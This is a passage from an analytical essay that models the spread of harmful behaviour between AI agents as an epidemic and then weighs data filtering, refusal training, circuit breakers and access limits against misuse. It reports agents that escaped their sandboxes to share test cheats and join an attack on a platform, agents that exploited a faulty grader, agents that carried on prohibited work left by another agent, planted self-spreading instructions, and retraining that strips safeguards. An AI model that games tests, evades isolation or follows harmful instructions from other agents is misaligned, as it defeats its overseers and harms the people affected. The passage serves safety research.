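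A commenter called Steve replied that differences cannot outweigh similarities in general. He and Manheim are very similar in anatomy, for example, and probably quite different in their taste in films. A difference matters only if it undermines the point the comparison is meant to support.

Manheim answered that people often do use the comparison carelessly. Manheim considers it acceptable to argue that COVID-19 showed the need to act early against exponential growth, but not that AI needs the same regulation as pathogens, because that ignores all the specifics.

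By that test, the differences Manheim lists weaken premise 2 only slightly. A lack of reporting rules may make safeguards harder to run, but it does not stop two safeguards from working together. The lack of transmission, which Manheim does not list, is a much more serious problem for the comparison. Manheim's worry about careless use still applies here, because anyone who hears that AI needs "vaccination plus distancing" may assume that a threshold and herd immunity apply too.

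### AI agents as hosts

Transmission does exist among AI agents. One agent can write a harmful instruction into a message or shared file, and another can read it, follow it and pass it on. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a security study of AI trading systems, gives a simple formula for the early phase of such an outbreak:

R = k × p

Here k is the number of agents that read each message, and p is the probability that a reader both follows the instruction and passes it on. Limits on communication reduce k, and resistance in the agents reduces p.

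Given these two factors, shrinking an epidemic may require both measures. In an illustrative forum of 100 agents where everyone reads every post and p is 0.1, R is 9.9. Making the agents five times as resistant reduces R to about 2, and so does limiting each post to 20 readers. Doing both reduces it to 0.4, so the instruction dies out.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* also points out that a tenfold gain in resistance achieves nothing if each message reaches ten times as many agents. In its analysis of a forum where every agent reads every message, even the most resistant model is past the threshold with more than ten agents.

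Wu, Ying and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent add recovery to the calculation in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). They define R0 as the number of other sessions (each one agent's run of work) that an affected session reaches, times the chance that each adopts the behaviour. A session no longer counts as affected once the agent corrects itself or someone isolates it, so faster recovery lowers R0, just as fewer contacts do.

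### Bad habits that spread by accident

The largest reported case of spread between agents happened without any attacker. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI were working on a test called ExploitGym in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). Greenblatt (2026) summarises an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 of the agents had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. Within four hours, they had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. About 700 of them also joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

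The sandboxes should have limited contact, but the agents found a way to communicate. A virus, by contrast, cannot arrange for two isolated people to meet. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Google DeepMind saw a similar pattern when it set 100 agents to work on 71 open mathematical problems. According to Import AI (2026), the group had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had got the other 34 marked as solved. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that only 14% of the agents cheated, while about a quarter audited the work, boycotted it or filed complaints. The exploit therefore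 spoiled almost half of the shared results even though most agents did not use it.

Neither case proves that contact caused the cheating, because the agents shared a goal and might have found the same shortcuts independently. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested the effect of contact experimentally. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents could submit honest code or report the fault, but some violated their instructions by writing code that passed the faulty test.

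In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and let each agent see the latest code from six neighbours. In every network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

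Some agents also cheated when they had no cheater to copy. In another of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, when there was no earlier work to see. R does not include such cases, and limits on contact would stop them from spreading but would not prevent them.

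Detecting the cheats did not stop them from spreading either. Vaid added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the shared record, nearly always one labeled as rejected. Rejecting a cheat is like diagnosing an infectious patient, and removing it from the record would be the equivalent of isolating that patient.

The cheating habit was easier to get rid of than most infections. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

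Vaid's results also depended heavily on the model. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% among agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model in all the large networks. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A network built from one model may therefore be almost entirely susceptible or almost entirely immune, whereas human populations are usually in between.

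### Harmful work passed from one agent to another

Wu and colleagues at Tencent studied more serious harm, but over only one step of transmission. They wrote 20 scenarios in areas such as medical privacy, finance and software release. Each model faced every scenario once as a legitimate task and once with a direct request to do something prohibited. In a third version, it took over unfinished work from another agent that was about to take the prohibited action. The percentages below are the shares of scenarios in which the model then took that action itself.

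| Model | Legitimate task | Direct harmful request | Unfinished harmful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

A model that behaves well on ordinary tasks can therefore be highly susceptible once another agent has gone wrong. GLM-5.3 resisted 80% of the direct requests but only 45% of the same actions when they arrived as half-finished work. A developer who tested its trained safeguards only with direct requests would overestimate how well it resists other agents.

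The numbers are rough because Wu and colleagues ran each model only once on each version of a scenario. They calculate that no harm in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 13.9%. They used a modified model to write the harmful work rather than waiting for it to arise, and they did not measure whether the affected agents passed it on. The experiment measured part of p in the formula for R but did not show an outbreak.

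Wu and colleagues examined contact separately. In one widely available set-up for testing agents, two supposedly separate environments could exchange data by default. Disconnecting the receiving environment from the network stopped the exchange. The team recommends both training agents to resist and correct unsafe behaviour and closing unintended channels between them. These measures correspond to vaccination and contact limits, but the team did not test them together.

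### Instructions that an attacker plants

Someone could also use the same channels to misuse agents deliberately. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a team of six a belief or goal and a drive to spread it. Some ideas were harmless, such as a love of whales, and others were harmful, such as the supremacy of AI over humans. The other five agents were supposed to be working on a software project.

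Ideas spread much better when the first agent could message everyone than when it could reach only one colleague, who could then reach the rest. Part of this difference may be because the researchers had selected the wording for its success in fully connected teams. Wording selected in the other network might have spread better there.

Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted the idea of AI supremacy completely in this test, while Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 were susceptible. But a model that resisted in one setting could be susceptible in another. When Papadopoulos and colleagues tested instructions to take a specific action, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

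Those tests used a chain of brief meetings, in which agents kept their files but lost their memory of earlier conversations. Papadopoulos and colleagues reason that an idea tends to spread exponentially if each infected agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance that a meeting passes the idea on. Their results imply that, after the first step, infected agents passed the instruction on in about half of the meetings, so more than two meetings per infected agent would be enough for exponential spread.

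Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions almost completely prevented infection. The warning still worked when the researchers searched for new wording to defeat it. In many cases, the warned agent also persuaded the infected one to delete the harmful instruction.

Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". Their search for ideas that spread mostly failed in a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message. They also looked at Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found attempts to spread such ideas, but none were very successful.

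Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cowpox*, a separate team from the one at Tencent, show what a literal threshold looks like in a network under attack. The agents meet in random pairs, and in each pair one agent can infect the other. If infection passes with probability β and an infected agent recovers with probability γ in each round, the infected share r changes at the rate

βr(1 − r)/2 − γr

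The division by 2 is there because only half of the agents can receive the infection in any round. If β is greater than 2γ, the infected share of agents settles at 1 − 2γ/β, and if β is smaller, the infection dies out. For example, with a recovery probability of 0.1, an infection probability of 0.8 leaves three quarters of the agents infected. Halving the infection probability to 0.4 leaves half of them infected, and any value below 0.2 ends the outbreak.

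The defence in *Cowpox* needs only a few protected agents. When they detect harmful material, they produce a harmless replacement that other agents pick up and pass along. An agent is immune as long as the replacement stays in its memory. Because the protection itself spreads, the live oral polio vaccine is a closer parallel than ordinary herd immunity, which works by removing routes for the infection. The weakened virus in the vaccine can pass from vaccinated children to people around them.

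Vaid's networks provide some evidence that a minority can protect others in this way. After three rounds, cheating was at 12% when the 64 honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. Both sets of networks had the same number of honest agents, so the improvement came from the warnings, not from the agents' places in the network.

An agent's position in the network can also matter a great deal. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents that had already agreed on which of two words to use. A committed minority then kept using the other word. In the most uneven network, the minority had to be about 35% of the population to overturn the convention if its members had few connections, 16% if they had random positions, and only 3% if they had the most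 connected ones.

These percentages support the lesson from epidemiology that an average can hide the importance of a few well-connected individuals. If the most connected agents are the best place to attack, they may also be the best place to put a defence, although Passaro and colleagues tested only the attack. The percentages are not thresholds for R, because a naming convention is not a harmful instruction and changes only when enough agents push against it.

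### The cost of suspicious agents

Like closures and distancing, defences against spread between agents can have drawbacks, because agents that distrust each other are less useful as a team. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured this with seven simulated agents running a chemistry laboratory. An attacker gave one agent a harmful instruction, and the researchers recorded how often the team avoided carrying it out.

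Without a defence, the teams avoided the harm in 76.7% of runs. General safety instructions raised this to about 87%. The researchers also tried "vaccines", false memories of having handled a different malicious request safely. The best version, in which the agent also remembered warning its colleagues, raised the figure to 90%.

Peigné and colleagues then gave agents unusual but harmless requests. Undefended agents accepted 87% of them. With safety instructions, acceptance fell to between 52% and 61%, depending on the wording. One version of GPT-4o dropped from 92% to 17%. Agents given the false memories still accepted about 88%, so in this experiment resistance did not always make the agents less cooperative.

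These were older GPT models, and the gap between 87% and 90% is too small to rank the defences with confidence. The loss of cooperation under safety instructions is much larger. The short warning that worked well for Papadopoulos and colleagues is also an instruction to be suspicious, so an operator should check how it affects ordinary teamwork before relying on it.

### The defences in agent networks are different ones

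Transmission between agents fits premise 2 much better than human misuse does, since it has hosts, contacts and a threshold at 1. But the defences that produced the clearest results were a warning in an agent's instructions and a false memory. These are not access limits, and they are not trained safeguards either, because they leave the model's weights unchanged. *Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for agent security, similarly distinguishes vaccines that consist of rules or prompts from vaccines that alter the model's internal workings.

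Training may well explain why Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat while other models often did, and Vaid considers it a possible reason for part of the difference. But the models differ in many ways, and no experiment here compared the same model before and after it was trained to resist this kind of spread.

Contact limits between agents restrict agents rather than users, so they are not access limits either. They apply even if every user is honest, as OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's researchers were. Banning a user could prevent a deliberate attack from starting, but it would not slow a harmful instruction already moving between agents.

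Agent networks may still become a larger part of AI misuse. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* expects that interaction between agents could outgrow interaction involving people before anyone understands how to make it go well. For such networks, Wu and colleagues at Tencent propose comparing matched runs with training for resistance alone, isolation alone, both, and neither, which would show whether the two work better together.

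## What trained safeguards achieve without access limits

The first half of premise 3 is that trained safeguards are inadequate alone. Open-weight models test this claim because no access limit applies to a downloaded copy. In the formula H = A(1 − a)(1 − s), releasing the weights sets a to zero. H, the number of successful requests, then depends only on A and on s, the share that trained safeguards stop. Users who can modify the model can also lower s. The test now matters for strong models as well as weak ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models.

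### Refusal training

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. Developers train it to refuse harmful requests later, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model answers many requests, people rate the answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated answers more likely. If raters score a refusal above an answer that explains how to make a nerve agent, the model becomes more likely to refuse. Developers can then use adversarial training, in which they look for prompts that get past the refusals and train the model to refuse those too.

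A model trained to refuse harmful requests has to learn a general rule from examples, and it can learn the wrong one. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained several small chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. When tested on new questions, one of the models refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

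Refusals also have to hold up against people who keep trying. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* says that skilled attackers got past the safeguards of major models about half of the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a safeguard could stop about 93% of them and still fail against half of the people who try ten times.

### Training-data filtering

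Filtering acts earlier, by keeping dangerous material out of pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a two-stage filter to remove text related to biological weapons.

In the first stage, a program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from about 24,000 biology documents. Roughly 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further review and went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain the unwanted material, and the filter removed those that scored above a threshold. Because the word search had already handled most of the text, running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

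It is hard to filter enough dangerous material out of training data without also removing useful text. A leaflet on food hygiene may mention pathogens several times, and an otherwise harmless news article may contain one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. For the same loss of medical ability, their models kept more knowledge of biology than models trained on document-filtered data.

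### Circuit breaking

Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced circuit breaking as an alternative to refusal training. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. Circuit breaking interferes with the activations that lead to harmful answers.

To add circuit breakers to a model, developers collect harmful and harmless texts, then train small additions to several of the model's layers. The training aims to leave the activations for harmless text unchanged and to turn those for harmful text at right angles to their original direction, so that later layers can no longer use the information they carried. Unlike refusal training, which teaches a model to decline a dangerous request, circuit breakers make the model unable to process the request properly.

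Circuit breaking changes a model that has already learned the dangerous material, and further training can undo it by accident. O'Brien and colleagues retrained models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological weapons, much as a company might adapt a model to its own documents. The circuit breakers quickly stopped working, while models trained on filtered data showed no gain in dangerous knowledge.

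### Which safeguard is more like immunity?

Refusal training and circuit breaking make a model withhold or mishandle knowledge it already has, while filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from acquiring that knowledge.

Refusal training works more like vaccination than filtering does. A vaccine exposes the immune system to a harmless form of a pathogen so that it recognises the real one, and adversarial training exposes a model to attacks so that it recognises similar ones. Filtering is more like inherited resistance. Most strains of HIV enter cells through a receptor called CCR5, and people born without that receptor are very hard to infect, even though their immune systems have never been exposed to the virus.

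Whether it is better to expose a model to harmful text or to filter that text out of its training data seems to depend on the harm. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to trick into bad behaviour. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as insulting people, which require no special knowledge. A model may need to have seen abuse to recognise it, so the vaccine comparison fits toxic language, but filtering appears to be the better protection for weapons knowledge.

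O'Brien and colleagues also tried a method closer to vaccination against weapons knowledge. They mixed false biology into the training data, expecting it to make the correct facts harder to learn later. The method did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on tests of the knowledge it was meant to suppress.

Developers can still train a model to refuse after filtering its training data. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, models trained without medical tokens refused new health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests more often. Rathi and Radford think these models only had to detect that a subject was unfamiliar. A model whose training data they had filtered by whole documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, so the filtering method can affect how well refusal training works afterwards.

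### What *Deep Ignorance* found

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the unfiltered data and the others on filtered versions. Some of these versions used only the blocklist, which removes more of the harmless text, and another used the full two-stage filter for the last part of training.

The team measured dangerous knowledge with a public test whose questions cover subjects related to biological weapons but are fairly harmless. Many questions were easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46%. The team therefore removed the most guessable questions and added a version in which the model could not compare the possible answers. The filtered models did no better than chance on this harder version. The team observed no loss of ability unrelated to biology on tests of general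 knowledge, common sense and reading.

The team then retrained the models on text about the filtered subjects, as a hostile user might. The filtered models substantially resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps, so the protection from filtering lasted more than ten times as long.

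Whether that is enough depends on how much time or money a person must spend to get past the safeguards and obtain harmful help. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of undoing the filter at less than $100 if suitable training text is available.

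Finding that text may be the harder part. The research dataset that O'Brien and colleagues used for retraining, along with related datasets and tests, reportedly cost more than 200,000 dollars to make. Someone who wanted real weapons knowledge would need more sensitive material and the expertise to judge it. But the team did not measure how good the text has to be, so evading the safeguards could cost anywhere from the price of the computing to much more.

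Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives after training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. This matters because many models can now search the web. Adding circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use a dangerous passage they were given, but no combination of safeguards that the team tested withstood every attack.

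The team points out that a person who can look up a dangerous passage may not need a model to repeat it. That is a fair answer for single facts, but it is less reassuring for a more capable model that could combine many sources and explain how to apply them. The small models in these experiments were not built to do that, and the experiments tested answers to questions, not help with a long project.

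### Later tests of filtering

Three studies from 2026 suggest that filtering removes more ability as models grow. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

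Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model's skill in any subject is mostly general knowledge of language, which filtering doesn't remove. A larger model learns more that is specific to the subject, so it loses more when that material is filtered out.

Roland and colleagues also developed GRAM, an alternative to filtering. It adds a small module to the model for each sensitive subject, such as virology, and directs most of what the model learns about that subject into the module. The developer can then delete the module before releasing the weights. In their tests, this worked about as well as filtering, both at removing knowledge and at resisting a small amount of retraining.

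GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were imperfect. When half the training data was unlabeled, a filtered model was about as good at the subjects meant to be removed as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training. With GRAM, the figure was 60%. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary and says the company has not used GRAM in any production model.

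The third study, by Maiwald and colleagues, is the clearest evidence that filtering is not enough. They studied protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of from sentences. Biologists use these models in research, and developers usually release the weights. The team left viral proteins out of the training data for models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

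From the smallest model size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, compared with 99% as much for other proteins. But retraining on viral sequences restored the lost performance, and this cost less than $80 in computing time even for the largest model.

Most of the relevant sequences are public, so attackers face little of the data shortage that O'Brien and colleagues hoped would slow them. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard and that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary. For this type of model, their conclusion is close to the first half of premise 3. However, recovery took more resources as model size increased, so it could become seriously difficult for much larger models.

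Developers may be able to make these safeguards even harder to undo. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also interrupted pretraining at regular intervals to make the model worse at medicine. Undoing both measures took 3 times as much retraining as undoing filtering alone at 113 million parameters, and 20 times as much at about 1 billion. The model's general ability declined only slightly.

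Undoing the stronger protection still took only about 2 million tokens, roughly one ten-thousandth of the text used in pretraining. The figure in *Deep Ignorance* is 300 million, but the two figures measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens a small model needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested specialist knowledge in a larger model.

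In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) re-tested the released *Deep Ignorance* models in short runs and dispute that the missing knowledge itself explains why these filtered models resist retraining. O'Brien and colleagues had already warned that other attacks might work better than theirs, so their 10,000-step result applies only to the attacks they tried.

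None of these follow-ups used a language model larger than the 6.9-billion-parameter ones in *Deep Ignorance*, and two of them used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Commercial filtering can also be narrower than the filtering in the experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexually explicit content in the training of the language model Beam, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training. Researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), so developers cannot be sure what to remove.

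### The purpose a model cannot see

In the essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a model usually lacks the information it would need to recognise misuse. This would be true even if nobody could tamper with the model. In phishing, for example, a criminal sends an email to get someone to open a harmful link. The email may say only that a deadline is close. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. To avoid writing any phishing emails, the model would have to refuse to write emails at all.

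Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most of the questions an attacker would ask concern ordinary laboratory work, so a model that was certain never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. They therefore want most defences, such as email scanners, to be outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever the user intends, so training a model to refuse to make them makes sense. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew this after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person shown consented. Many developers block all nude images anyway, and they consider that a worthwhile tradeoff. A safeguard that ignores the user's purpose can be reasonable if refusing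 honest users does little harm.

Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The case of nude images suggests a more specific reply. For a small part of biology, such as methods for making a virus spread more easily, one misuse could do enormous damage and few people have an honest need for the knowledge. A developer can use filtering to withhold it from everyone without judging anyone's purpose, though this also denies it to virologists who have a good reason to ask.

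The reply applies to few cases beyond these. Attacking a computer system takes largely the same skills as writing and repairing software, which is one of the main things people want from these models. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when harmful and useful abilities overlap this much, no method may be able to separate them. Removing the ability to write phishing emails is harder still, because it would mean removing the ability to write a plausible email.

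Later events have weakened one part of the original essay. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information on creating pathogens was readily available online and was not the hard part of making a weapon. By late 2025, according to the update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. *Deep Ignorance* also showed that a developer can give a model some protection that withstands a good deal of tampering.

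But the same experiments support the essay's main point. The filtered models were safe when they had to rely on memory and less safe when someone gave them the right document. The protein models were safe until someone spent $80 retraining them. O'Brien and colleagues write that the risks of an open-weight model depend partly on the resources and goals of people outside the developer's control. Whether a model's ignorance of virology keeps anyone safe depends on who has the model and what other resources they have.

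### Tampered copies

Retraining a model takes some skill, and Maiwald and colleagues note that some people who might misuse a model currently lack that skill. Trained safeguards could therefore stop many users of a downloaded model, even though experts can remove the safeguards. But an expert can publish the modified copy, and everyone else then only has to find and download it.

The update to the *International AI Safety Report* describes numerous open-weight models that people have already retrained to carry out harmful tasks or to switch off safeguards. Modified open-weight image generators are now the most common tools for making AI-generated sexual images of children. Requests for such images are among the few that Narayanan and Kapoor thought a model should be trained to refuse.

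The first half of premise 3 is well supported for misuse of this kind. The evidence is less complete for biological weapons, because the first person to attack a filtered language model also has to obtain dangerous text of good enough quality before there is a useful copy to share. The experiments have not established how long that would take.

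## What access limits achieve without trained safeguards

The second half of premise 3 is that access limits alone are inadequate. In the formula H = A(1 − a)(1 − s), s is zero for a model with no trained safeguards, so the number of successful requests depends only on how many harmful requests people would send and what share of them the access limits stop.

Claude Mythos 5 is a fairly close example of access limits without trained safeguards. Anthropic describes it as the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5, but with the safeguards lifted in some areas, and released it only to a small group of infrastructure providers and people who defend computer systems. But Fable 5's safeguards are more like filters than training, because they pass questions on sensitive subjects to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 may therefore still refuse some requests because of how Anthropic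 trained it.

### Fewer users or fewer requests

Access limits can reduce the number of people who use a model or what each of them can do with it. Suppose N people would try to misuse a model and each would send q requests, for a total of A = N × q harmful requests. An identity check lowers N, and a usage cap lowers q. If the check turns away 40% of these people and the cap halves the requests of the rest, only 30% of the harmful requests reach the model, so a, the fraction prevented, is 0.7.

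| Access limit | Effect on who can use the model | Effect on what a user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Keeps out people who fail it or refuse to take it | None directly |
| Vetted access | Admits only approved people or organisations | Often gives them abilities that the public does not get |
| Usage cap | None | Limits how many requests they can send |
| Account ban | Removes users one at a time, usually after misuse | None for those who remain |
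| Staged release | Starts with few users and adds more | May start with a weaker version |
| Full withdrawal | Removes everyone | Ends all use |

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could vet users. The developer would decide which uses justify access to a dangerous ability and ask applicants what they intend to do, much as research institutions review hazardous experiments in advance. It would also check who the applicants are, using government-issued ID, lists of suspected terrorists and the applicants' past queries. After granting access, it would look for signs that an account has changed hands or that its use has suddenly grown.

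Many access limits come from banking, where people have also found ways around them. American banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split theirs over several days or accounts, until lawmakers made this a crime. A usage cap on a model has the same weakness unless an identity check ties each account to one person. A cap also matters much less when a few answers are enough. It can hinder a criminal who wants a million phishing emails, but someone stuck on one step of making a pathogen may need only one good answer.

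An access limit by itself can only admit people to a whole model or keep them out. Shah and colleagues would rather not exclude people entirely because of one dangerous ability. They suggest requiring permission only when a user tries to use that ability, or offering the public a version without it and vetted users a version with it. The first option needs a filter that recognises such requests, and the second needs a way to build a model without the ability, such as filtering the training data.

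### Trusting the people who pass

Anthropic first released Mythos in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and agencies access so that they could fix vulnerabilities in their own systems, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). OpenAI has a similar programme with several tiers. The most permissive, GPT-5.5-Cyber, is for defenders who need to test whether an attacker could exploit a flaw, according to the news site Claw Times.

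OpenAI uses other safeguards besides vetting even for this small group. GPT-5.5-Cyber still blocks requests to steal credentials, deploy malware or break into other people's systems. Since 1 June 2026, individual members who use the most permissive models must also log in with a method that resists phishing, because anyone who steals an approved user's password also gains their access.

Vetting checks a person at one moment, and afterwards they may make a mistake, fall out with their employer or lose control of their account. Suppose a programme admits 1,000 people and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of misusing the model or letting a misuser in. If these risks are independent, the probability of at least one such case in a year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Without trained safeguards, the model would help the misuser with anything it was capable of doing.

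Developers can limit what an approved person can take away. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose this for biological data that could help an AI model design more dangerous viruses. Approved scientists would run their code on a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that passed a check could leave. Health researchers in England already work with patient records this way. They also suggest watching for unusual behaviour, such as a burst of downloads in the week before someone leaves their job. They acknowledge that this monitoring may raise many false alarms because it still lacks good records of normal use.

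These measures would make misuse by insiders harder, but they apply to data rather than to a model's answers, which a scientist can read on a screen and remember.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. It switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

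Withdrawal is the quickest safeguard for a hosted model. Fable 5 was then available to hundreds of millions of people, and very few contact limits could reach that many in an evening.

The cutoff was also much broader than the order required. The government had singled out foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. Health authorities have similar trouble telling who is infectious when a disease spreads before symptoms appear. Identity checks could make narrower limits possible, as testing does in an epidemic, but a developer has to set up the checks before the emergency.

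It is unclear how much misuse the withdrawal prevented. According to Spencer Fane, the government acted after researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards, found software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic found in tests that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both still available, could produce the same results. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the government's order gave no details of its security concern that would let anyone test the opposite view. If Anthropic was right, the order denied attackers very little that they could not get from another model.

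The models came back in stages. On 26 June, the government cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions, 9to5Mac reported. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day, 19 days after the order. In exchange, DW reported, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. The government can bring the restrictions back if the company doesn't do this.

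Some of the burden remained after users regained access to Fable 5. RANE, a risk intelligence company, noted that the model would now fall back to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government next restricted a model before its public release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to limit a model's release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it had told the government which companies they were. On 8 July, the government cleared the model for a broad launch.

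A limited release is less disruptive than a withdrawal because nobody has yet built their work around the model. But OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and complained that it kept the best tools from cyber defenders, among others, according to University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. During the roughly 12-day preview, a hospital that wanted to check its own software had to use an older model unless it was a partner.

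Both episodes also gave the government a say in who could use the most capable models. An executive order of 2 June had stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) argues that the government created a licensing system anyway, without authority from Congress. Conner accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he worries that a president could secretly approve one political party as a trusted partner and leave out the other. By October, the government still had not published its framework for such decisions, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

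Governments can abuse contact limits too, for example by banning protests in the name of public health. But everyone can see a closed school or an empty square, while someone denied access to an AI system may never find out who was admitted instead, or why.

### When the cost is worth paying

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, offer a way to weigh a restriction against what it costs legitimate users. They multiply two ratios:

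- The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit of legitimate use.
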